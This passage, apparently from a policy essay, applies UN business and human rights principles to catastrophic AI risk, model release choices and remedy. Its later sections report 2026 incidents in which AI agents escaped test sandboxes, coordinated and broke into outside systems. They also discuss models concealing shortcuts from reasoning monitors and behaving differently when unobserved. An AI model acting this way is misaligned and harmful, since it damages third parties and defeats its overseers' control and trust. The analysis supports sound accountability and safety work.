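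This deals with not knowing who the residents will be, but Parfit's problem would remain even if someone had a list of their names. The better defence is that rights set a minimum. A girl in Mumbai in 2180 whose water is poisoned lacks something she has a right to, even if her parents would never have met under a cleaner policy. Her complaint does not depend on comparing her life with another she might have had.

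But the defence works only if the girl will exist. The Principles define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist", and after extinction there would be none. Read literally, this means a company would violate future residents' rights if it left Mumbai poisoned in 2180, but not if it left the city empty.

Other parts of the text fit that reading poorly. They require each generation to act as a trustee of the Earth for later ones. Where conduct threatens the planet's ability to sustain human life, Liebenberg and colleagues call for strong precaution and place the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed. The burden grows with the "scale, scope, and irremediability" of the threat, the same three measures that define severity in the UN Guiding Principles. The text's list of violations by states includes developing AI systems that threaten future generations' full enjoyment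 of their rights. The text also requires companies to extend their due diligence to people not yet born.

It is uncertain how small a risk this covers. States' duty to respect future rights concerns conduct that creates a "substantial risk" of violations, and a one in a million chance may not count as substantial. Their duty to prevent harm begins with "reasonable grounds for concern", a looser test that such a chance might meet if there were good evidence for it.

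### Peoples, trustees and consent

If groups have rights, the victims of extinction include peoples that already exist. International law recognises that peoples have rights, including self-determination, and it treats the destruction of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as a crime distinct from killing its members. Group rights therefore distinguish the two technologies without any appeal to the unborn, because eight thousand scattered deaths would not destroy any such group, while a shared catastrophe would destroy them all.

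Appealing to a group's claim to survive works better for particular peoples than for humanity as a whole, because philosophers disagree about what "humanity" means, as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. Carelessly endangering a group is also still not genocide, which requires intent to destroy the group. And the group's claim must be weighed against its members' claims to any benefits the risky technology would bring them.

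Trusteeship suggests a duty owed to no particular person. Someone who owns the last copy of a great book arguably should not burn it, even if no reader has a right to it. Some philosophers similarly think humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, beyond the welfare of the people in it. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* argues against such views because of the conflicts they create. Even if the duty is real, no rights-holder could claim or waive it, so a company looking only for harms to rights-holders, as the UN Guiding Principles require, would leave it out.

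If everyone alive consented to a risk, none of them could complain about being exposed to it, since people may accept risks that no one may force on them. But requiring everyone's consent would let any one person block vaccines as well as weapons. A defender of risky technology can appeal instead to what each person would have reason to accept. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing everyone this year and is expected to cut each person's chance of dying from disease by one in 10,000. The benefit to each person is a hundred times the risk, so on Frick's reasoning no one alive could reasonably object.

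That argument depends on the size of the risk and on who benefits. If the chance of catastrophe were one in a thousand, the risk to each person would be ten times the benefit. If the medicines reached only rich countries, everyone else would bear the risk without benefiting.

It also leaves out people not yet born, who cannot agree to a bargain. Liebenberg and colleagues want institutions such as guardians, ombudspersons and reserved seats in parliament to represent them. A guardian could object to environmental damage on behalf of the people who would later live with it. But if the risk is that no one will be born, she would have to explain whom she represents, since the people harmed would never exist.

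## Is a developer responsible when others misuse a capability it releases?

In most of the philosophers' examples, one person endangers another directly. But when a developer releases a model that can break into computers, nobody gets hurt unless someone else decides to attack. The attacker deserves most of the blame, but under the UN Guiding Principles the developer may share responsibility, and what it has to do depends on how it was involved.

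### Cause, contribute or directly linked

Under Principle 13, a company *causes* a harm if its own conduct is enough to bring about the harm. It *contributes* if its conduct combines with someone else's, or makes someone else's abuse more likely. It is *directly linked* if it did neither, but a business relationship connects its operations, products or services to the harm. Conduct includes omissions as well as actions.

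As with the hiring tool, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help with the remedy. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its leverage but need not provide a remedy. Ruggie (2016) explained in a letter that if leverage fails, ending the relationship must be an option, particularly when the abuse is severe and nothing improves within a reasonable time.

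Companies have a duty to remedy harm only if they cause or contribute to it, so they have a reason to argue that they are merely linked to it. In 2017 the UN human rights office, OHCHR, advised on where this boundary lies for banks. It was answering questions from BankTrack, a campaign group that had accused banks of playing down their responsibility for what clients do with loans.

OHCHR advised that a bank contributes to a client's abuse if it encourages or facilitates it. Facilitation depends on what the bank could foresee. Suppose a bank finances a construction project that has a clear risk of forcing people from their homes. If the bank knew or should have known of that risk and did nothing to make its client prevent it, the bank contributed to any displacement that follows. If it took reasonable steps and the client evicted people anyway, the bank would normally only be linked to the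 evictions.

The category therefore depends on the company's conduct, not on whether harm occurs, and it can change over time. A bank that learns of a client's continuing abuse and takes no reasonable steps may eventually count as contributing to it. A lack of leverage does not remove a company's responsibility, because OHCHR treats a company's involvement in a harm separately from its power to stop it.

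Releasing a model that can hack seems a clearer case of facilitation than making a loan, because an attacker may lack the skill to attack without the model, whereas a client who is refused a loan can often borrow the same money elsewhere.

### What a developer should foresee

A company can foresee misuse without intending it. Cecely Richard-Carvajal, who advises companies on technology and human rights, gives the example of Bluetooth trackers. They were meant for finding lost belongings, but stalkers soon began hiding them in women's handbags. *Human layer of AI* (Runyon, 2026) describes her workshops, in which staff role-play as bad actors to spot such uses before launch. She thinks a safety process is credible only if it can delay or stop a launch.

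A developer that has measured its model's hacking ability can hardly claim that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. Under a "should have known" standard, the same is true of a developer that chose not to measure it, if a reasonable developer would have run the test. Published guidance helps to establish what is reasonable. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) recommends that developers identify potential misuse, factors that could lead to catastrophe, and human rights harms as parts of the same risk process. It is for users of a voluntary American government framework, but notes that courts or insurers may expect companies to follow such guidance as part of due care.

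This standard is much broader than criminal complicity. According to the United Nations commentary on Principle 17, the usual international test for aiding a crime is *knowingly* giving practical help or encouragement that has a substantial effect on the crime. A developer that should have expected attacks, but knew of none in particular, would probably not be complicit under that test.

OHCHR's advice excludes conduct that has only a trivial or minor effect on what the wrongdoer does. This would normally excuse a laptop maker, even though it can foresee that laptops will be used for cybercrime. For an AI developer, the dispute is about how much the model adds to what attackers could already do.

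### One model, three releases

Suppose a developer trains a model that can find unknown flaws in common software and write working code to exploit them. A criminal gang uses it to shut down a hospital network, and patients die because their operations are delayed. The developer's responsibility depends partly on how the gang got the model.

| | Vetted partners | Monitored service | Downloadable weights |
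|---|---|---|---|
| How the gang got it | Stole a partner's login | Opened accounts under false names | Downloaded a copy |
| What the developer can see | Activity by known organisations | Requests, but not always who is behind them | Almost nothing |
| What it can do after the attack | Cut off the partner | Close accounts, add safeguards, withdraw the model | Warn potential victims and help them repair flaws |
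| What would make it a contributor | Careless vetting, or ignoring signs of theft | Weak safeguards, or ignoring known abuse | Publishing when serious misuse was foreseeable |

Anthropic took the first route with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026 it announced that it would give the model to Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and other organisations so they could look for flaws in their own products. It warned that the model might be able to power cyberattacks if software makers could not test it first, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) reported. In the model's system card, a published account of its abilities and safety tests, Anthropic said it did not make the model generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities.

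About 50 partners had access at first. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements. If a thief used a partner's login despite those precautions, Anthropic would probably only be linked to the attack, but it would be contributing to the attack if it had noticed the theft and left the account open.

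In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release would need highly robust safeguards, and that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built them yet. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that safeguards prevented ordinary users from hacking infrastructure, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, a version with some of those safeguards lifted. The new safeguards may well have been adequate, but Principle 21 calls for companies to provide enough information for others to judge their response, and a developer that changes its position within a week should explain what changed.

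A company can also combine broad release with restricted access. In September, OpenAI said it would release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers because the model had reached the company's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

A developer that runs the model on its own computers can still correct a mistake. The US government's June order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could work because the models were offered as a service. If people had downloaded the weights, the order could not have retrieved their copies.

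Attackers have found ways around monitoring. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attacks using AI had risen markedly since September. According to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the agency partly blamed "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software send requests to a hosted model, so a reseller can pass on access to people the developer would have refused.

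A developer can look for resellers among accounts that seem to serve many unrelated users. If it finds one and does nothing because the account pays well, it starts to contribute to the attacks. It cannot run this check on open models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that a developer sees misuse only of its own models. More sophisticated attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched.

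### Why the duty falls before release

Under OHCHR's account, a company linked to an abuse can become a contributor if it learns of the abuse and fails to act. This assumes that the company can still do something, as a bank can by withholding its next payment. A developer that has published its model's weights has almost nothing left to withhold, so it could never become a contributor through later inaction. If that were the only way to become a contributor, the developer that gave up the most control would have the least responsibility.

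It is also unclear whether someone who anonymously downloads a model has a business relationship with its developer. The commentary on Principle 13 includes any entity "directly linked to its business operations, products or services", which might be broad enough to cover the downloader. But a lawyer could reasonably argue that a developer has no relationship with someone it has never dealt with.

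Both difficulties disappear if the developer is judged on its own decision to publish. The developer should then ask before release whether publishing would contribute to foreseeable harm. This standard is stricter because, under Principle 13, a company should avoid contributing to harm but need only seek to prevent or mitigate harm it is linked to.

Before release, a developer has complete control over whether anyone gets the model. This is better than leverage, which in a strict sense it doesn't have yet, because there is no wrongdoer whose conduct it could change. The developer gives up some control when it admits partners, more when it opens a service to the public, and nearly all when it publishes the weights.

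Under the principles, due diligence should start well before a launch. But companies usually do much of the work later, when they track results, hear complaints and put pressure on their partners. With open weights, tracking results can improve only the next release, so the developer has to do the work before release. Some of it has to happen before training ends, because a thief can copy weights as soon as they exist.

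This does not rule out publishing weights. A developer could try to remove the model's hacking ability, then pay experts to restore it, as an attacker would. If the best version the experts produced added little to the tools already available, publishing the weights could be reasonable. The developer could also release the model first to partners, then as a service, and only then as weights. This would give it evidence before each wider release, while it could still decide not to proceed.

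### Does withholding a model do any good?

One argument against restricting a model is that someone else will soon release a similar one. Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. In June 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute warned that open models could soon gain similar cyber abilities, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

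If so, restricting the model gives defenders time, and the value of the restriction depends on how they use it. Anthropic reported that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and fixing them. At a hypothetical rate of 30 repairs a day, defenders would need about 11 months to fix 10,000 flaws, which is most of the expected head start. At five a day, they would need more than five years, and withholding the model would protect much less of the software.

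The British agency's evidence also gives open-model developers a partial defence. It found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, that their AI tools gave them no capability a typical attacker could not already get, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A developer could therefore argue that it contributed little to any one attack. But the agency also found that the tools made attackers faster and more persistent, and made attacks cheaper to run at scale. A model that adds little to each attack can still cause a great deal of harm if it makes attacks cheap enough that many more take place. The findings also concern attacks already under way, and might not hold for a stronger open model.

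Restricting access to a capability also harms people. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations will probably need the most advanced cyber tools to defend themselves, and it had given access to about 200. It had good reason to start with organisations whose failure could affect more than 100 million people. But a rural clinic that writes its own booking software has to wait, and may face attackers who have an equivalent model before it gets access.

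The UN Guiding Principles are awkward to apply to the trade-off between releasing a model and withholding it. Under Principle 11, doing good does not offset a failure to respect human rights, so a developer could not excuse an attack on one hospital by pointing to a thousand others that its open model protected. A clinic that a withheld model could have protected has a weaker complaint, because a company need not promote rights and the developer did not create the flaw in the clinic's software. This favours caution, even when release would save more people than it harmed. Someone who judges the decision by its total effects would reject that asymmetry. A developer should at least compare the people release would harm with those it would protect before assuming that withholding is safe.

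### What makers of arms and spyware owe

Other industries have long sold products that customers may use to abuse people. In a 2022 note on the arms sector, the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights held that arms companies have their own responsibility to assess how customers may use their weapons, even when a government has licensed the export. By the same reasoning, a government's permission to release an AI model would not show that the developer had met its responsibility.

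In papers published in 2020, B-Tech, the UN project on technology companies, advised companies to look for harms arising from what customers do with their technology, and to address them through design, sales decisions and contracts. US State Department guidance on surveillance tools from the same year is more specific. It advises exporters to examine the human rights record of the government agency that wants to buy, limit what the product can do, and reserve the right to stop updates and support if the buyer misuses it.

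These methods fit a model with vetted users quite well, but vetting has limits. The Israeli company NSO Group said it sold its Pegasus spyware only to vetted government agencies, and in 2019 it adopted a human rights policy based on the UN Guiding Principles. In 2021 an international group of news organisations reported that its customers had used Pegasus against journalists and activists. Checking that each buyer was a government agency did little to prevent this abuse, because the abusers were the vetted customers.

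Misuse of AI more often comes from someone the developer would have refused to serve. An anonymous account has no human rights record to examine, so developers have to rely on monitoring for much of what weapons sellers achieve by vetting buyers. Developers have even less control over open weights. An air force needs spare parts and a spyware customer needs updates, so the seller keeps some influence for years, whereas a model's weights keep working without any help from the developer. Publishing them is closer to publishing a weapon's blueprints than to selling the weapon, so guidance for sellers is less useful.

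### How far the EU directive reaches

The European Union turned part of this framework into law in 2024 with its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive. The directive covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities". That chain includes upstream suppliers involved in designing and making a product, but the only downstream businesses it includes are partners that distribute, transport or store the product for the company. The chain does not include how customers use the product.

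A developer could therefore have to examine the working conditions of people who label its training data, but not how a gang uses the finished model. A hosted model may have no downstream chain, because this part of the definition covers only products, not services. The directive also excludes the distribution of weapons and dual-use items under export control once a government has authorised the export, which is nearly the opposite of the Working Group's position on arms.

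Amendments agreed in December 2025 left this limit in place and reduced the number of companies covered. The directive now applies to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and over €1.5 billion in annual turnover, and to foreign companies with that much turnover within the EU. Companies must comply from July 2029. Google easily meets the threshold, but a small laboratory that published a dangerous model would not be covered, although it would have the same responsibility as Google under the UN Guiding Principles.

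A claimant might still argue that training and publishing a model are the developer's own operations, which the directive covers. This reading is plausible because the developer makes those decisions itself. But lawmakers deliberately left customers' use out of the chain of activities, and a court might not let a claimant include it as part of the developer's own operations.

### When the information is dangerous

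People need to know about a danger before they can protect themselves or object to it. Principle 21 calls for companies to be open about their impacts, but it also says their communications should not "pose risks to affected stakeholders". This exception can protect, for example, a worker who has complained about her employer. With dangerous capabilities, the affected stakeholders include nearly everyone, and the details that would let them check a company's conduct might also help someone attack them.

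In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail two attacks that researchers had found using Mythos Preview. They improved on earlier attacks against HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES, a very widely used cipher. The paper explained that neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little conflict between publishing the details and preventing misuse.

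On 5 December, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to protect the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers and uses different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries.

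They also did not name the affected algorithms. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reported on official warnings issued three days earlier. Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), found no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

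Keeping the methods secret is easy to defend, since publishing them could give attackers a working technique before most organisations had replaced their systems. Withholding the algorithms' names is harder to defend, because a hospital that knew which ones were weak could replace those first, though attackers would also learn where to look. The companies at least gave a useful instruction that applies whichever algorithm is weak, and they set a deadline of the first half of 2027 for moving their own systems.

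Withholding the dates is harder to justify under Principle 21. The companies said they reported the weaknesses to the US government "promptly", but outsiders can't check that without knowing when the companies found them. Exact dates might reveal something about how fast the unreleased models are improving, but that is much less dangerous than revealing an attack.

The companies also consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. That is sensible if the government is helping to protect the public. But the NSA intercepts foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so a dissident abroad has reason to worry about what it could do with the findings before she changes her software. She is an affected stakeholder, and her interests may conflict with the government's.

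Security researchers usually report ordinary software flaws privately to the maker, then publish them after a fixed period, often 90 days, whether or not they have been fixed. That works less well for a flaw in mathematics, which no single company can fix and which may take years to remove from every system. A longer deadline could still limit the secrecy. In the meantime, the companies could give independent cryptographers from several countries confidential access to the findings, the dates and the record of who has access. The cryptographers could then tell the public whether the warning was accurate and the response fast enough. The group would have to be small, because each additional reader would slightly raise the risk of a leak. Someone other than the two companies and the US government should choose its members.

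## Is a developer responsible when its own system acts against instructions?

When someone misuses a model to carry out an attack, responsibility starts with that person, because they chose to attack. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins that no person had chosen to carry out. The UN Guiding Principles have no passage on such cases, because they are based on the assumption that people, or organisations made up of people, do the harm.

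### The July 2026 incidents

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, to measure their full ability. The AI agents, copies of a model that carry out computer tasks on their own, were supposed to stay in a sealed environment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that could not solve their tasks got onto the internet and searched for the answers. They worked together through an improvised message board and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

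Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company had told the police but did not yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the incident to its own agents on 20 July, after an alert about its own network, and disclosed the link the next day. It isolated the research model and paused some training. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

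The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model reached a database of real records. Another published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, including one at a security company. The third stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

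Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests while it added safeguards. It also paused riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, in test runs that its first review had missed. A much wider search then found no others as severe.

Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue for the time being, but California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had created a public nuisance and broken the state's unfair competition law. The state wants civil penalties and a court order changing how OpenAI operates, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, 2026).

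### The developer's own activity, or something new?

On the simplest reading, OpenAI *caused* the break-in, because its own conduct was enough to bring it about. An AI agent is not a separate party like a supplier, a customer or a government, so the company running it is the only party to which its conduct could be attributed.

OpenAI's account also describes human decisions and omissions. Staff chose the tasks and reduced the safeguards. In late May, a team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these tests. It calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

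There is legal precedent for holding people responsible for software that acts without further direction. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) cite a 1991 ruling that upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program damaged computers across universities, government and the military. They think a prosecutor could call it reckless to disable safeguards on a model built to find software flaws while leaving it connected to the outside world.

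The case for a new category begins with the *responsibility gap* that the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that when a learning machine acts in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee, society must either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this idea to AI agents, which neither developers nor users fully control. OpenAI wrote of "dangerous actions that no human directed". Some of its agents declined to take part in the hacking. Another hesitated, then continued after a fellow agent posted a message telling it to go ahead. No one at OpenAI could have predicted that exchange from the instructions.

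The law that makes employers liable for their employees does not cover AI agents. The law professor Gabriel Weil said that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats an AI agent very differently, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that an AI cannot be an employee because it is not a legal person. Another law professor, Ryan Calo, doubted that a criminal case would succeed, because prosecutors would have to show at least recklessness. He expected foreseeability to be easier to prove next time, now that such an incident has happened.

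These difficulties arise mainly in laws that depend on intent or foreseeability. Under Principle 13, a company can cause a harm without intending or foreseeing it. A company that unknowingly poisons a well still owes the villagers a remedy. By the same reasoning, a developer is responsible for the harm its agents cause and should remedy it even if nobody could have predicted it, though the unpredictability may reduce the blame.

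Public opinion seems to support holding the developer responsible. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) found in experiments that participants who saw an AI as a leading cause of harm still held its developer causally responsible. They judged a developer that ran no safety tests about as harshly as one that ignored its test results for profit. Popular judgements can be wrong, but they carry some weight here because Ruggie based companies' responsibility on what society expects of them.

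Treating the agents' conduct as the developer's own also works when several companies are involved. An outside firm, Irregular, built the environments in which Anthropic's models got loose, and neither company noticed the error. Both companies may have contributed to the harm and may owe a remedy. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to prevent a repeat, but it does not settle how two companies should divide the cost.

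The framework is harder to apply to what the company should do next. A company that causes harm should stop, and OpenAI could stop because the agents were running on computers it controlled. If the agents had copied themselves elsewhere, telling the company to stop would have been useless. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes agents that keep operating after their owner dies, or behind anonymous shell companies, so there may be nobody left to instruct. A new category of involvement would not help with this, but a duty that applies earlier would. A developer should not run a system that it could not shut down if the system ignored its instructions.

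### Danger before there is a customer

The research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in had no customers. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed an internal model that the company had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A review conducted only before launch would miss both models.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who directs a security research centre at Georgetown University, called companies' internal use of their models an "enormous blind spot". She wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no existing policy on frontier models would have required the companies to tell the public, or even a government, what had happened. She proposed running the usual pre-release tests on a company's best internal models every quarter, and perhaps placing inspectors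 permanently inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks.

The text of the UN Guiding Principles has no such gap. The United Nations Working Group on Business and Human Rights wrote in 2025 that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights "across the life cycle of AI systems". Consultation is harder, because a company can't always identify the affected parties in advance. A firm that makes a hiring tool knows that it will affect job applicants. But OpenAI could not have consulted Hugging Face as an affected party before the test, because the agents picked Hugging Face only after the test had begun. Anthropic's model had no information that the security company existed when it published the software that compromised the company.

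A developer could still consult the kinds of organisation that an escaped agent would probably reach, such as hosting platforms and public software libraries. These organisations might ask for warning of risky tests, or for the phone number of someone who can halt a run at night. But they would be speaking only for themselves, and the people whose data they hold might oppose the tests altogether.

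The incidents also show that due diligence can itself do harm. A developer has to find out whether its model can hack before it can choose suitable safeguards, and in July the harm came from that testing. Skipping the tests would leave the danger unknown, so the tests need their own risk assessment. OpenAI's data suggest that this assessment should check whether the tasks can be solved. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable, verify that the environment is sealed, and tell the model what it must not do.

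### When the system misleads its assessor

Advanced models may behave differently when they are being checked, unlike an employer's hiring tool, which ranks applications the same way whether or not anyone is checking it for bias. Many advanced models write out their reasoning before acting, and developers read it for signs of trouble. But if a developer penalises a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer of them.

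If a model learned to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, that would undermine the tracking that the UN Guiding Principles call for. A developer that counted only the shortcuts its model discussed could record a large improvement while the model was still taking them. Anthropic tries not to train on models' reasoning, out of concern that this teaches them to hide it, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs.

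In its first account of its July incidents, Anthropic concluded that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, as they had written in their reasoning. In its later assessment, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' stated beliefs. When it replayed parts of the most worrying run, by Claude Mythos 5, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. In answers to later questions, the model was also readier to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see those answers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors would have missed the incident because it accepted the model's written claim that nothing was real.

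Human rights auditors already deal with factory managers who keep false records and coach workers before inspections, so they arrive unannounced and interview workers away from their bosses. Replaying a model's run with altered evidence is a similar check for deception. But a factory auditor who avoids being deceived can recognise a locked fire exit, while Anthropic's attempts to examine Mythos 5 internally produced only weak evidence about whether its statements matched its internal state. The company's audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A clean audit of a model should therefore count for less than a clean audit of a factory, and a developer should limit what the model can access in case the audit is wrong.

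Outsiders also need enough access to check the developer. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on six days' work at OpenAI's premises. Their investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, so it left out the late-May warning signs that staff had failed to escalate. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had withheld the logs of its incidents. He wrote that without them, nobody outside the company could evaluate its assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour.

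### Near misses

Human rights belong to people, so a break-in at a company is a human rights harm only if it violates someone's rights, for example by exposing their private messages. The Hugging Face incident, the best known of those in July, may therefore be a less serious human rights harm than a less famous one. The agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly sought test answers, although they also obtained some private data. In the less famous incident, one of Anthropic's models downloaded a company's user data in bulk and deleted records, which is easier to describe as a violation of people's privacy.

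Other escapes may harm no one. California alleges that OpenAI told state officials it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give full details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). Casar asked Anthropic how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, and whether it had told anyone. He says Anthropic did not answer. The Decoder reported that METR, an evaluation organisation, has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

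Suppose each of 80 escapes had an independent 1 percent chance of seriously hurting someone. The chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55 percent. There would be about a 45 percent chance that none did, and the company would then have no human rights harms to list despite the risk.

Due diligence covers potential harms, so a careful company would treat each escape as evidence about what might happen next time. But none of the 31 principles mentions near misses, and several steps depend on someone having been hurt. Remedy requires a victim, and a complaints channel works only if someone knows there is something to complain about. Even the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had not noticed the break-ins, so they could not have complained.

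Safety regulators handle near misses better. NASA has collected confidential reports of aviation near misses since 1976. The OECD's AI monitor separates incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which plausibly could. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is its entry on the break-ins by Anthropic's models. METR wants AI companies to log misbehaviour systematically and investigate the worst cases in depth, ideally through independent researchers. Such a log would supply some of the missing evidence about how likely a catastrophe is.

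Honest logging creates a legal risk for the company, since anyone suing it could use a list of 80 lapses. The US aviation regulator partly solves this by waiving penalties for many unintentional violations that pilots report themselves. AI regulators could offer similar protection for near misses, as long as it excluded escapes that hurt someone and warnings that a company ignored.

### Losing influence without an escape

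People could also lose control of AI without any system disobeying. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of this work, each replacement may be sensible, but people lose bargaining power. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that no longer need workers can also use their wealth to shape the law, which weakens people's influence further. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which they consider an existential catastrophe.

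Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes *decisive* risks, which are single overwhelming events such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, from *accumulative* risks. Accumulative risks build up through smaller disruptions, including manipulation, surveillance and violations of rights, until society collapses under a shock it could once have survived. If she is right, some of the harms human rights groups already document may be early stages of a catastrophe, and the dispute over whether concern about extinction distracts from those harms is partly mistaken.

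Safety thresholds are poor at detecting this kind of loss because they concern what a particular model can do. A tax agency might replace its appeals officers with an AI system that makes fewer mistakes, answers within minutes and passes every test for weapons knowledge and escape attempts. Ten years later, the agency could have nobody who can decide a case without the system, and officials could be unable to tell whether it has applied parliament's changes to the rules.

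Human rights law describes what those citizens have lost. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives every citizen the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. Article 1 gives all peoples the right to freely determine their political status. Someone assessing the tax system against these rights would ask whether voters could still change or abolish it, and could do so long before anything resembling a catastrophe.

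A defender of the system could reply that the voters chose it, and that self-determination includes the freedom to delegate. That argument is good only while voters can reverse the decision, because the Human Rights Committee regards self-determination as an inalienable right of peoples, and one generation of voters has no authority to give it up for the next.

It is harder to say which company is responsible. The tax agency's supplier has not stopped anyone from voting. If a thousand suppliers each replace a few officials, each can say that its effect on democracy is trivial, and under OHCHR's advice trivial effects do not count as contribution. The state has the direct duty to protect political participation, and it can also see the combined effect. But the state may itself come to need its citizens less, so it would have to set limits while voters can still make it do so.

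## What can remedy mean when a harm cannot be repaired?

Under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that causes or contributes to a harm should help remedy it. After the July 2026 break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic could at least attempt this, because the organisations their agents had attacked still existed and could work out what they had lost. A catastrophe might kill the people owed a remedy, bankrupt the company responsible, or close the courts that would have ordered it to pay.

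### What the third pillar promises

Under Principle 22, a company should carry out its part in the remedy "through legitimate processes". According to the United Nations commentary, the company will typically have to cooperate with the courts when someone alleges a crime.

Under Principle 25, when a business abuses people's rights within a state's territory or jurisdiction, the state must take appropriate steps to give them access to an effective remedy. Courts are the main route to a remedy. Under Principle 26, states should lower the barriers to using them, such as high costs, a shortage of lawyers and rules that prevent group claims. According to the commentary, people also face a barrier if they cannot get justice where they live and cannot sue in the company's home country.

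Principle 27 adds state bodies other than courts, such as ombudspersons, because courts cannot handle every complaint. Principles 28 to 30 cover processes outside the state, including complaints channels that companies and industry bodies run.

Under Principle 31, all these processes except courts should be legitimate, accessible, predictable, equitable, transparent and compatible with human rights, and whoever runs them should learn from the complaints. A company that runs its own channel should also consult the people the channel is meant for. An AI developer would probably find the equitable test hardest to meet, because complainants must be given reasonable access to information and expertise. A woman who suspects that an escaped AI agent copied her medical records would need the developer's logs to show it, and Anthropic did not give its logs even to a US congressman.

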